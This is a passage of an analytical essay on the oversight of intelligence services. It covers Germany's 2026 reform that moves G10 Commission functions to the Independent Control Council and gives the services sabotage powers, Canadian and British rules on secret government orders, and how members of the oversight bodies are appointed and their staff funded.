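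Journalists and human rights organisations challenged the rules in the Federal Constitutional Court and won on 19 May 2020. The judges held that the German state must respect the secrecy of communications wherever it acts, including those of foreigners in other countries. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2020), the court found central parts of the BND Act incompatible with that right and with the freedom of the press, and gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to replace them. One of the defects, according to the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2021), was that no independent body checked whether the BND complied with the law.

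The Independent Control Council, created in response, began work in January 2022 with six full-time members drawn mainly from Germany's highest courts. The Control Panel elects them for twelve years. They approve foreign surveillance in advance, and a second branch of the Council, staffed by officials, later inspects what the BND has done. The Council reports to the Control Panel, which forwards the report to the Bundestag. Under the text published by the Bundesregierung (2021), the Chancellery may attach comments and the panel may attach its own assessment.

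As a result, the Council's full-time senior judges now decided whether the BND could listen to a conversation between two people in Kabul, but if one of them was in Cologne, the G10 Commission's five volunteers decided. Wetzling and Vieth-Ditlmann (2023) found in *Mehr Rechtskontrolle wagen* that the Council had far more resources and greater institutional independence than the Commission.

The Council's oversight also had gaps. Wetzling (2024), in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, pointed out that the Council had no mandate to check how the services gathered publicly available data or bought personal data from companies. A service could therefore buy a person's location history without seeking the permission it would need to intercept it. Wetzling also considered the rules on metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, inadequate, and noted that several other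 intrusive methods needed no prior approval.

On 8 October 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled on the BND's power under the G10 Act to scan traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of cyberattacks. The court accepted that the threat of cyberattacks could justify such scanning, but found the existing rules inadequate. They did not do enough to remove purely domestic communications or to protect the most intimate conversations of foreigners abroad, and they let the services delete their logs too early for a proper check.

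The judges also criticised the commission itself. In strategic surveillance it has to work like a court because it takes the place of one, since hardly any of the people affected will ever learn of the search and sue. The judges did not think it could do so with honorary members and no guarantee that any of them had judicial experience. They gave the Bundestag until the end of 2026 to pass new rules. Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, a submission for Reporters Without Borders, assessed the government's draft reform against this ruling and found the draft inadequate.

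The 2024 ruling applied only to strategic surveillance, so the commission could keep ruling on taps like the one on the engineer. But once the Bundestag had to find a professional body for strategic surveillance, it had little reason to keep volunteers for the rest of the commission's work.

### What the 2026 reform moves to the Council

The cabinet adopted its bill on 12 August 2026. According to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*, it combines a new law for the domestic service, a new law for the BND and the first separate statute for the Independent Control Council. The Council takes over the functions of the G10 Commission and must approve intrusive measures in advance. The bill does not cover the Military Counterintelligence Service, which received its own law earlier in the year.

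The bill moves the powers in the G10 Act into the laws governing the individual services. Bäcker (2025) had recommended this to the Bundestag's defence committee the previous October, in *Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Herrn Prof. Dr. Matthias Bäcker*, because the G10 Act was, in his view, out of date. Even Görlitz (2026), a severe critic of the bill, wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* for the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte that this made the law clearer.

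The reform transfers power mainly to judges, but the Control Panel remains the Bundestag's general overseer of the services, and the Council reports to it. According to Hausding, Nina Warken, the minister in charge of the Chancellery, told the Bundestag in September that the reform would also strengthen parliamentary control. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wo BND und Verfassungsschutz künftig hineinschauen dürfen* (2026) mentions that politicians had discussed a stronger panel during the debate.

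Eikonal is the best argument for the planned replacement. One cable carries German and foreign traffic together, but the law divided that traffic between two approvers and, before 2016, left part of it with none. A single body that rules on all the traffic can examine the real purpose of a connection. The Council's members also have time to read the files and enough standing to refuse approval. Article 10 still allows the arrangement, because it requires a body appointed by parliament, and the Control Panel elects the Council's judges.

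The chief argument against it concerns the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, who has until now inspected the services' databases independently of the bodies that approve surveillance. Görlitz objected that the July draft transferred most of this work to a Council with too few staff and too little technical expertise to do it. Kelber (2026), a former commissioner, also wrote in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* that the bill weakened independent supervision.

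Their concern has merit, and better staffing would only partly address it. Overseers with overlapping duties waste effort and let a service play one off against another, but each can also catch what the other has missed. After the merger, the organisation that approved a measure will also have to find out whether it went wrong. The Council's two branches separate these tasks to some extent, though officials in one branch may hesitate to report that the judges in the other were misled.

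The government also gave outsiders little time to find such problems. Associations had about ten days in July to comment on a draft of 707 pages. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, called the deadline unreasonably short, as did the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German Bar Association. The Anwaltverein also objected that the draft would ban the BND only from deliberately targeting lawyers for monitoring, and that the BND might use what it accidentally picked up from their clients' conversations.

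### From listening to sabotage

Germany's intelligence services have so far collected information and left action to the police. This separation dates from the years after the Nazi dictatorship. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the reform will change this by allowing the domestic service to disable weapons and explosives, block or redirect data during a cyberattack, delete or falsify data that an attacker has stored, and feed false information to the people involved. The government's usual example is an officer who finds a bomb-maker's chemicals and swaps them for harmless powder.

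The BND gets similar powers abroad. It may take a state-backed hacking group's servers offline or, in a defined threat situation, disable a chemical weapons laboratory or a drone factory.

The rules on who must approve active measures, and when, are less clear than those for surveillance. According to Großwald's summary of the cabinet bill, the Council must approve BND attacks on weapons facilities and hackers' infrastructure, while the BND may counter an immediate threat it encounters during an operation. The summary also mentions review after the fact for active measures in general. Most likely, the most serious planned actions need approval and urgent ones do not, but much then depends on how "urgent" is defined.

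According to beck-aktuell, the domestic service faces high hurdles and always needs prior approval to enter a home secretly, whether to copy data from a device or to disable a weapon. The BND's power to enter homes in Germany was more controversial. Three days before the final vote, the governing parties added a prior check on this power in an amendment of almost a hundred pages. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) published the amendment in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* and expected the check to have little effect, though they acknowledged small improvements in oversight and better protection for lawyers, journalists and others with a professional duty of confidentiality.

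Prior approval matters more for sabotage than for surveillance, because a service can end a wiretap and delete the recordings if a reviewer objects later, but it cannot undo the destruction of a laboratory or the death of someone inside. There is also less time to seek approval. An attack on a power grid may be over within minutes, and a rule that always required three judges to meet first would make the sabotage power useless in the cases that best justify it. A sensible law would keep the urgent exception narrow, require the service to report each use within hours, and ensure that the Council's later findings had some consequence for the officials concerned.

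Judges can rule on whether an attack on a foreign factory is lawful, but they are in no position to judge whether it is wise, even though the factory may belong to a state that will retaliate. Görlitz asked whether such operations need the Bundestag's consent, as armed missions by the German military do. The government can fairly object that an operation could not stay secret if the chamber debated it, but the Control Panel, a small, cleared group of legislators, could consent on the Bundestag's behalf. The panel already consents to the choice of routes in strategic surveillance, so a vote on planned sabotage abroad would extend a familiar procedure to a more dangerous activity.

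### The vote of 13 November

The Bundestag passed the amended bill by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, the far-right AfD and the Left Party voted against it, and the Greens abstained (Rath, *BND und Verfassungsschutz*, 2026).

Supporters stressed the threat from Russia and Germany's dependence on its allies. In recent years foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tips about several planned terrorist attacks, partly because the German services lacked the powers to find the plotters themselves. Deutschlandfunk's *Kommentar* (2026) welcomed the reform as making the country safer. The Greens' Konstantin von Notz called it a good day for Germany's security and credited the coalition with much of the bill, according to the record in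 Bundestäglich's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). But his party had objected since September to the plans for secret operations inside Germany.

An AfD speaker told the chamber that every expert at the committee hearing had found the law largely unconstitutional. His party opposed the bill, but Leisegang and Biselli also reported that experts considered it unconstitutional and expected it to reach the Constitutional Court. DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) had reported warnings about crossed red lines as soon as the cabinet adopted the bill. The objections concern the new powers at least as much as the new Council, so the court could strike down some of the powers and leave the Council in place.

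The Bundestag's vote did not by itself bring the law into force, because a bill must also pass through the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and the Federal President must sign it before publication. The G10 Commission continues to rule on interceptions until the new provisions take effect. The government has a strong reason to hurry, since the Constitutional Court allowed the BND to keep scanning international traffic for cyberattacks under the defective rules only until 31 December 2026.

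## Laws that send secret orders to a few legislators

Governments can also act in secret by giving orders that others must carry out. A minister might order a telephone company to remove a supplier's equipment from its network and forbid it to mention the order. In an emergency, a cabinet might make a regulation and not publish it. Such orders bind people, but the public cannot read them. Overseers of the intelligence services may never come across them, because a company or a police force carries them out.

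Secret orders are in one respect easier to oversee than intelligence operations. An order has a text and a date, so a law can specify who must be told of it and how soon, whereas officials can argue about whether an operation was important enough to report. Canada has laws of this kind from 1988 and 2026. British ministers have so far resisted such a law. Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled on when a few members may take a secret decision for the whole Bundestag.

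### Unpublished orders under Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's *Emergencies Act* lets the cabinet rule by order for a limited period after it declares an emergency. Either House can end the emergency by voting the declaration down. Section 61 normally requires the government to lay each order before both Houses within two sitting days. Twenty MPs or ten senators can then force a debate on revoking or amending an order, but the change takes effect only if both Houses agree.

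Regulations can exempt an order from publication in the *Canada Gazette*, the official journal. The government must then refer the order within two days to the Parliamentary Review Committee, a committee of both Houses. It includes at least one MP from every party with 12 or more members in the Commons, along with Senate leaders or their nominees. Members and staff swear an oath of secrecy, and the committee considers the order in private. Within 30 days of receiving the order, the committee can revoke or amend it by adopting a motion.

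A few legislators therefore have more power over a secret order than either House has over a public one. This makes sense, because the committee could hardly persuade both Houses to revoke an order without telling them what it was. Neither NSICOP nor the ISC has a comparable power.

The committee's power has limits. An order takes effect before the committee sees it, and the committee cannot backdate a revocation, so an order to seize property might already have been carried out by the time members met. The Act sets a minimum membership but no party balance, so a government with a majority in both Houses could probably secure a majority on the committee too. Sections 61 and 62 also give members no express right to see the intelligence behind an order.

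British law has no similar procedure for sending emergency regulations secretly to a few legislators. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. This is stricter, but a British government that wanted a secret emergency rule would look for another legal basis, which might have no parliamentary check.

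### The emergency of February 2022

Justin Trudeau's government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, against protests and border blockades by opponents of vaccine mandates and other Covid-19 restrictions. During the emergency, which ended on 23 February, the review committee that could have revoked a secret order did not exist. The Commons and the Senate gave the committee its orders of reference on 2 and 3 March, according to an interim report quoted on openparliament.ca.

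If there is no committee when the government makes an unpublished order, the Act counts the two days from the committee's creation. But orders expire with the emergency, so by March there would have been nothing left to revoke. The delay probably did no harm in 2022, because the government published its two main instruments, including the one that let banks freeze protesters' accounts, and no unpublished order has come to light. Still, one committee member remarked, in openparliament.ca's record, that Parliament had been unable to set up the committee as quickly as the Act seemed to contemplate.

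Committee members could also have read a secret order but would have struggled to judge whether the threat behind it was real. Marc Gold, the government's representative in the Senate, told senators during the emergency that members would swear the oath but would not see highly classified material, according to rdnewsnow's *Emergencies Act committee members will take oath of secrecy*. NSICOP's members have the clearance to check whether a threat is real, but they cannot revoke an order.

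The Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency published its final report, *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties*, in December 2024. The Emergencies Act also requires a separate inquiry to report within 360 days after an emergency ends, and that inquiry reported in February 2023. The committee was supposed to be the faster check, reporting at least every 60 days while an emergency lasts, but its final report took almost three times as long as the inquiry's.

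Parliament could easily fix most of these problems by naming the committee at the start of each session and having its members security-cleared in advance, so that the committee could receive an order on the first day of an emergency.

### Canada's secret orders to telecoms companies

Canada's newer law covers orders that a government might make in ordinary times. The first version, Bill C-26, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued, and the government reintroduced it largely unchanged as Bill C-8, according to *Canada's Bill C-8*, a guide by the law firm Osler. C-8 received royal assent on 15 June 2026 as *An Act respecting cyber security* (Government of Canada, 2026).

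Its first part amends the *Telecommunications Act*, and the Government of Canada's consolidated text of that Act already includes the new powers. The cabinet may forbid a telecoms company to use anything from a particular supplier, or order it to remove that supplier's products from its network. The industry minister may stop a company from serving a named customer, block an upgrade, or order the company to do or not do "a specified thing". Such an order must be necessary to secure the telecommunications system and reasonable in relation to the threat. It cannot require a company to intercept private communications or decode encrypted ones.

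Any of these orders may forbid everyone to disclose its contents or existence. Before imposing secrecy, the cabinet or the minister must consider whether a narrower ban would be enough, and how secrecy would affect the government's transparency and accountability. The people who want the secrecy therefore answer these questions themselves. A Bloc Québécois amendment to C-26, read out in a committee debate on openparliament.ca, would have let only the Federal Court impose secrecy, on the minister's application. Osler notes that when C-8 was before the House, amendments requiring a judge's approval for the orders themselves were ruled out of order.

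Section 15.22 instead requires the minister to notify NSICOP and NSIRA of every order with a secrecy clause within 90 days after it is made. This partly makes up for the lack of a general duty to inform in the NSICOP Act.

Ninety days is a long time to wait for notice of a cyber security order. If the minister cut a company off from the network on the first day, NSICOP might not hear of it until the company had lost its customers. Ninety days is also the normal deadline for publishing an order in the *Canada Gazette*, so the cleared committee may learn of a secret order no sooner than the public would learn of an ordinary one. The Emergencies Act allows only two days to notify overseers, in what would usually be a worse crisis, although a government might argue that officials dealing with an attack should not have to stop and write to them.

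The duty is also weakly worded. If an order is not secret, the minister must send the people it names "a notice containing the order" within seven days. NSICOP need only receive notice "of the making of the order", which could be a single sentence. It can then ask for the text and the reasons, and the department must supply them unless an exception applies. NSICOP has no right to Cabinet confidences, and this exception is likely to matter a great deal for orders that the cabinet makes. The papers showing why ministers banned a supplier altogether may therefore be harder to get than those behind a narrower order from the industry minister alone.

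NSICOP has one useful way to check that it is being told everything. The minister must report to Parliament each year on the number and nature of all the orders, how many companies they affected and why they were necessary. Members can subtract the published orders from the total and see whether the remainder roughly matches the number of notices they received. An unpublished order without a secrecy clause would make the figures differ, but the company would be free to talk about it.

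Companies can also challenge an order in the Federal Court. The judge cannot base a decision on evidence the minister has withdrawn. Osler points out that the law does not provide for a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who could test the government's secret evidence on the company's behalf. This makes NSICOP and NSIRA more important, since they may be the only outsiders to see the full case for an order.

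The second part of C-8, the *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), extends the approach beyond telecoms to other services that the cabinet designates as vital. The cabinet may direct their operators to take specified measures to protect critical computer systems. These directions are automatically secret. An operator may reveal one only as far as it must to comply, so it could not take a complaint to its MP, and the Act makes no exception for telling NSICOP. The minister must notify NSICOP and NSIRA of every direction, again within 90 days. According to the official text of 21 June 2026, these provisions were not yet in force.

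### British directions withheld from Parliament

The United Kingdom gave ministers similar powers over telecoms companies in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. A minister can designate a supplier as a risk to national security and direct companies to limit or stop their use of its equipment. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, and sent directions to 35 companies. The minister must lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, unless that would be against the interests of national security. The Huawei direction was public, but if a minister withholds a direction, the Act does not require the minister to tell anybody in Parliament that it exists.

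The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend this model to other essential services and to digital infrastructure. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) confirms that the bill covers data centre operators. When the government introduced it in November 2025, the threshold was a capacity of one megawatt, or ten megawatts for a data centre that a business runs only for its own use. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December.

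Clause 43, as it stood in February 2026, let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to act if its systems had been compromised or were under threat in a way that put national security at risk. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the example of an energy company having to remove a hostile state's hackers from its network. The Secretary of State could also direct a company not to report a weakness to its regulator until it was fixed. Clause 55 required ministers to lay directions before Parliament, with the same exception for national security, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026).

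Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer asked in committee on 10 February whether the government had considered a duty to report to the ISC. Narayan replied that general parliamentary scrutiny was the best way to ensure wide accountability. Spencer then asked how anyone would know about a direction that ministers had kept from Parliament for security reasons, saying that "the whole thing could be entirely secret" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026).

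He pressed Narayan to confirm that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even the directions that ministers had to redact. Narayan answered "Yes", according to the official record as Spencer later quoted it. In a letter of 19 February, Narayan wrote more cautiously that other forms of scrutiny "could be used", such as private reading rooms or briefings for individual shadow ministers. Spencer complained about the change from "will" to "could" when the committee met again on 24 February (TheyWorkForYou, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

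He was right to, because under the letter's approach ministers would decide whether to show a withheld direction to anyone, and would choose who saw it. John Healey's briefing on the Afghan data breach had already shown that one shadow minister can do little with secret information.

Narayan's better argument was that publicity would often do no harm, so he expected ministers to lay a wide range of directions before Parliament. If so, the ISC would have only a few left to read, and the duty would impose little burden. The ISC's remit does not list the department responsible for the bill, to which the government could also object, but it does cover GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre and would probably supply much of the evidence for a direction. The ISC could already ask GCHQ for that evidence if it knew the direction existed.

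Labour and the Conservatives have swapped positions on whether withheld directions should go to the ISC. When the 2021 Act was going through Parliament, Labour MPs wanted this and Conservative ministers refused. The merits of the proposal have hardly changed in five years, which suggests that parties resist it because they are in government.

The final law may differ from the February text. In August 2026 ministers proposed new measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). Government amendments listed that month in the *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026) also reworded the bill's description of the directions. A supplier ban would give ministers more reason to issue directions, so it would matter more who reads the withheld ones.

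### When nine members may decide for the Bundestag

Germany's best precedent comes from the euro crisis. In 2011 the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a rescue fund set up by the euro countries, was helping governments that could no longer borrow at affordable interest rates. The German government needed the Bundestag's consent for many of the fund's decisions. A new law let a panel of nine budget committee members give that consent in especially urgent or confidential cases.

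The Bundestag elected the panel's nine members on 26 October 2011. Two Social Democrat members of the Bundestag sued, arguing that the panel deprived them of their share in parliament's responsibility for the budget. The Federal Constitutional Court issued an injunction that stopped the panel from acting until the court had ruled.

On 28 February 2012 the court largely agreed with the two members. Under Article 38 of the Basic Law, each member of the Bundestag represents the whole people, so each has an equal right to take part in the Bundestag's decisions. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that the Bundestag may exclude members from budgetary decisions only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, not for the convenience of a small group, and only if the exclusion is strictly proportionate.

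Only one of the panel's tasks passed this test, according to the Bundestag's *EFSF Sondergremium*. The nine members could still consent to the fund's purchases of government bonds on the secondary market, where investors trade bonds already issued. Secrecy was essential to these purchases because traders who learned of one in advance could push up the price and defeat its purpose. The fund's other measures, even urgent ones, could not go to the panel.

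The ruling concerns members who decide in place of the Bundestag. It does not prevent a law that only sends a secret order to a few of them, because no member loses a vote when the Control Panel receives a document. The ruling would matter if the Bundestag wanted the panel to approve planned sabotage abroad. The constitution requires the whole chamber's consent for some operations, such as armed missions, and letting a small panel decide on those would take a right away from every other member. The panel's vote would be much easier to defend for operations that do not require the chamber's consent, because it would add a check.

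The test also makes sense for countries whose courts would never apply it. Canada's Emergencies Act meets it fairly well, because the review committee acts alone only on orders exempt from publication and both Houses keep the power to end the emergency. Its weakness is that the government, by exempting orders from publication, decides which ones Parliament as a whole may see, and no one has to show that publication would defeat an order's purpose.

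### The rules compared

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power over the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Emergencies Act | An emergency order exempt from publication | Two days after it is made, or after the committee is set up | Parliamentary Review Committee | Revoke or amend within 30 days |
| Canada: Telecommunications Act, as amended in 2026 | An order with a secrecy clause | 90 days | NSICOP and NSIRA | None; they may review it |
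| Canada: Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act (not in force in June 2026) | Any cyber security direction | 90 days | NSICOP and NSIRA | None; they may review it |
| UK: Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | A direction withheld on national security grounds | None | Nobody | None |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as of February 2026 | A direction withheld on national security grounds | None | Nobody by law; ministers may offer a briefing | None |
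| Germany: euro rescue law after the 2012 ruling | A bond purchase by the EFSF on the secondary market | Before Germany agrees | Nine members of the Bundestag | Consent or refuse |

Legislators have the most power over the secret orders that governments are least likely to need. Canada has used the Emergencies Act once since 1988, and the German panel kept control of only one kind of financial transaction. Ministers can use the cyber security powers in ordinary times, but under those laws legislators receive late notice in Canada and may receive none in Britain. A government gives up little by accepting a strict check on a power it rarely uses, so the Emergencies Act is weak evidence that ministers would accept the same check on orders they expect to make regularly.

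## Who appoints the members, pays the staff and keeps the body in being

A government can weaken an oversight body without withholding documents. It can pick members who are unlikely to cause trouble, leave their office short of staff, or delay appointing a committee after an election. Ministers need not issue a veto or give reasons for any of this, and few people outside parliament notice.

### The British Prime Minister's list

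The UK Prime Minister decides who can sit on the ISC but no longer chooses its chair. Each House can appoint only people the Prime Minister has nominated, so a House that rejects a nominee must wait for another. The Prime Minister does not have to follow the Leader of the Opposition's advice on nominations. Filling a single vacancy can take more than four months. Maria Eagle gave notice in September 2023 that she would step down, and the Commons appointed her replacement in January 2024.

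Members are fairly secure once appointed. Under the 2013 Act they serve until Parliament dissolves, unless they resign, leave their House, become a minister or are removed by a vote of their House. The Prime Minister cannot dismiss them. The Prime Minister also used to choose the chair, but the Act gave that choice to the members.

Boris Johnson's government tested that change in 2020. Press reports in March named Chris Grayling, a former transport secretary, as Johnson's preferred chair. Defty (2020), in *Where is the Intelligence and Security Committee*, thought this choice would suggest that Johnson wanted a more compliant committee than the one led by Dominic Grieve, who had criticised the government for failing to cooperate. Defty also warned that Grayling could not count on the support of a majority of the members.

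Five of Johnson's nine nominees were Conservatives, so Grayling would win if they all voted for him. At the committee's first meeting, on 15 July, Julian Lewis, another Conservative and a former chair of the Defence Committee, stood against him and won with his own vote and those of the four opposition members. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party the same day. Grayling left the committee in August. The party readmitted Lewis after five months, and he remained chair until the 2024 election.

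The 2013 reform worked, but only by one vote, and Johnson could have prevented the defeat by leaving Lewis off the list. A future Prime Minister will presumably vet the nominees more carefully. Lewis also took a considerable risk, because an MP expelled from their party cannot normally stand for it at the next election. He had been in the Commons since 1997 and could take that risk more easily than a younger member who hoped to become a minister.

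In Germany, the party would probably have got its way. Under the Control Panel Act, members who leave their parliamentary group lose their seats on the panel, so a party can remove a rebel from the panel by expelling them from the group.

### Three empty seats on the Control Panel

The German government has no formal part in choosing the Control Panel. The parliamentary groups nominate candidates, and each candidate needs an absolute majority, which is 316 votes in the 630-seat Bundestag elected in February 2025. This protects the panel from the Chancellor, but the parties that keep the Chancellor in office can still influence who is elected to it.

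The Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025) lists the nine candidates the parliamentary groups put forward in June 2025. Three came from the Christian Democrats, two each from the AfD and the Social Democrats, and one each from the Greens and the Left. Das Parlament reported that six won a majority. The Bundestag rejected Martin Hess and Gerold Otten of the AfD and Heidi Reichinnek, who co-chairs the Left's parliamentary group. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats together held 328 seats, enough to elect or block any candidate.

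Opponents of the AfD candidates object to giving them access to what the panel learns. The domestic intelligence service classified the party as extremist in May 2025, though it suspended the label within days while the party challenged it in court. An AfD member of the panel might hear about investigations of party colleagues, or about informants close to them. Members of the Bundestag also worried about some AfD politicians' contacts with Russia.

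The AfD can reply that it came second in the election and that its voters have a right to be represented in all of parliament's work. Its better argument is that if a domestic service misused its powers against an excluded opposition party, that party's rivals would be the only legislators in a position to find out. The Bundestag did elect an AfD member in 2018, the former public prosecutor Roman Reusch, so an absolute majority can judge a candidate separately from the party.

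Excluding the Left is harder to justify. The party had held a seat on the panel for years without making oversight unworkable. Many Christian Democrats reject cooperation with it on principle. That is a poor reason to deny a smaller opposition party a part in overseeing the secret services, though it is a respectable reason to refuse a coalition.

A lawsuit would probably not have filled the seats. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court let the Bundestag keep the Greens off the small panel that approved the services' budgets. It accepted that secrecy could justify the exclusion, though two judges dissented. In September 2024 it rejected the AfD's complaints about committee chairs, whom the majority may choose by election. Under these rulings, a group may nominate candidates, but other members need not vote for them.

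The AfD nominated Hess and Otten again on 5 May 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2026). On 4 November the party's candidates to chair the petitions, interior and legal affairs committees all lost their elections, according to the Bundestag's *AfD-Kandidaten bei Ausschussvorsitzwahlen gescheitert* (2026).

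The vacancies also changed the balance inside the panel. The vote of June 2025 gave the governing parties five of the six filled seats and left Konstantin von Notz of the Greens as the only opposition member. If the Bundestag had elected all nine candidates, the governing parties would have had five of nine seats. The panel needs a two-thirds majority to take the government to court. The four opposition members of a full panel would have needed two votes from the governing parties to reach it. Von Notz would need at least three, even if only sitting members counted towards the total.

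The Christian Democrats also supply the chair. Their parliamentary group backed Marc Henrichmann for the post by 177 votes out of 183, according to *Wahlergebnisse Fraktionssitzung* (2025). The Chancellor's party therefore leads the body that oversees the Chancellor's intelligence services. The ISC's chair, the Labour peer Lord Beamish, also belongs to the governing party.

Saxony-Anhalt, one of Germany's 16 states, shows how quickly a majority can lose control of such rules. Two AfD members joined the state's own control panel in the autumn of 2026 and now oversee the office that classes their state party as extremist. Manns and Schwab (2026), in *Vertrauen auf Zeit*, see little legally wrong with the election. They point out that the AfD can now also use the mechanisms the previous state parliament had used to try to keep it out. Any rule that lets a majority choose overseers it considers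 trustworthy will also let the next majority decide who is trustworthy.

### Canadian members who serve at pleasure

Canada gives its members the least security. Under the NSICOP Act they hold office "during pleasure", so the cabinet can remove a member at any time without having to give a reason, and neither House has to vote on it. A Prime Minister annoyed by a member like Lewis could recommend his removal the same day. Lewis also could not have been elected chair in Canada, because the chair is chosen on the Prime Minister's recommendation.

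A Prime Minister who wanted to remove a member might prefer to promote them, because a dismissal would attract attention. David McGuinty, a Liberal MP, chaired NSICOP from its creation in 2017 until December 2024, when Justin Trudeau made him public safety minister. He became responsible for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which he had been overseeing a few days before. Nobody has shown that the prospect of office softened his reviews, and the committee's report on foreign interference in June 2024 was severe. The appointment also gave the country a minister who knew the subject. But committee members from the governing party know that the Prime Minister, who reads their reports, also appoints the cabinet.

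### An office inside the department it oversees

The ISC's nine members are legislators who serve part-time, so how much the committee can examine depends largely on their staff. These staff are civil servants, employed by the Cabinet Office since 1994. This was unobjectionable while the committee oversaw only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. In 2013, however, it also began to oversee two units of the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, and was therefore overseeing part of the department that employed its staff.

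Both sides agreed at the time that the office should leave the Cabinet Office, and they planned to move it to Parliament. They found this impossible and settled for safeguards inside the Cabinet Office until they could think of something better. In May 2025 Beamish said the government had "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*.

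The cuts are easy to document. In 2013, ministers and the committee agreed on 15.1 full-time posts and an annual budget of £1.84 million. For 2024/25 the Cabinet Office allowed 9 posts and £1.425 million, a cut of 40 per cent in posts and 23 per cent in money even before inflation. The figures in the Intelligence and Security Committee's annual report show what happened meanwhile to the organisations it oversees:

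| Office | Staff in 2013 | Staff by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ISC | 15.1 posts | 9 posts |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

All the organisations that the committee oversees have grown, and their combined spending is £3 billion a year higher than in 2014. The committee does not need to grow at the same rate, because a single good question can address a large amount of spending, but it says that it was at times unable to carry out its statutory functions. In the two years to March 2025 it made one visit to the intelligence community. Its inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing, begun in May 2021, was still open almost four years later. The committee wants to bring in specialists for technical subjects like this one, but says it cannot with its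 present number of posts.

Money is only part of the explanation. The office could not fill even the posts it had, and its staffing fell to the lowest level in more than twenty years. Its staff have to work on site, have less freedom over leave and cannot easily work flexible hours, while other civil servants in London can often work from home. An independent employer would face much the same problem, since staff cannot read top secret files at home, but it could offer better pay to compensate.

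The committee's complaint of "interference" is harder to assess, because it says its staff came under exceptional pressure but has given no public example of an official trying to change a finding. Darren Jones, then the minister responsible for the Cabinet Office, told the Commons in February 2026 that the committee was strongly independent and that its staff did exemplary work, in an exchange reproduced in *Cabinet Office* (Lewis, 2026). The committee's own reports partly support him, because intimidated staff would probably not have criticised the Cabinet Office so bluntly. Control of the budget is a more serious threat to independence, because an official can reduce scrutiny by leaving a post unfunded, without mentioning any particular inquiry.

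### More staff but no independent office

In 2024 the Intelligence and Security Committee asked for 15 temporary posts on top of the original 15.1. The Deputy Prime Minister agreed shortly before that year's election, but officials had not acted when Parliament dissolved, and the new committee had to ask again. Written confirmation came on 13 May 2025, twelve days after Beamish had publicly declared an "oversight crisis". Talks had been going on since January, so the publicity may only have sped up the decision. By December 2025 the committee was recruiting.

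The Intelligence and Security Committee has made less progress on leaving the Cabinet Office. In March 2024 its members unanimously chose a model in which the committee's office would become a separate legal entity, linked to Parliament through a board. This would probably require amending the 2013 Act. In July 2025 Keir Starmer promised to explore every option for securing the committee's independence, and the committee welcomed the promise.

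Jones said in February 2026 that the government was still considering whether to employ the staff separately. His colleague Dan Jarvis confirmed the increase in money and staff in an answer of 15 April, published in *Intelligence and security committee*, but said only that officials were working with the committee on "the best operating model for the future". There has been no public sign since then that an independent office exists.

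The arrangement caused a difficulty that year. On 4 February the Commons demanded the government's papers about Lord Mandelson through a humble address, a formal motion that calls for documents. The Cabinet Office prepares these papers for publication and refers passages to the ISC if it wants to remove them on grounds of national security or international relations. Cabinet Office employees therefore help the committee judge whether their own employer wants to remove too much.

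An MP asked in May whether the new money would pay for legal advice from outside the government. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government did not comment on the committee's resourcing decisions, according to *Intelligence and security committee*. Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, wrote to Beamish on 5 November that the police had cleared more of the papers for release and that her officials would contact his secretariat about redactions.

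### Staff in Canada and Germany

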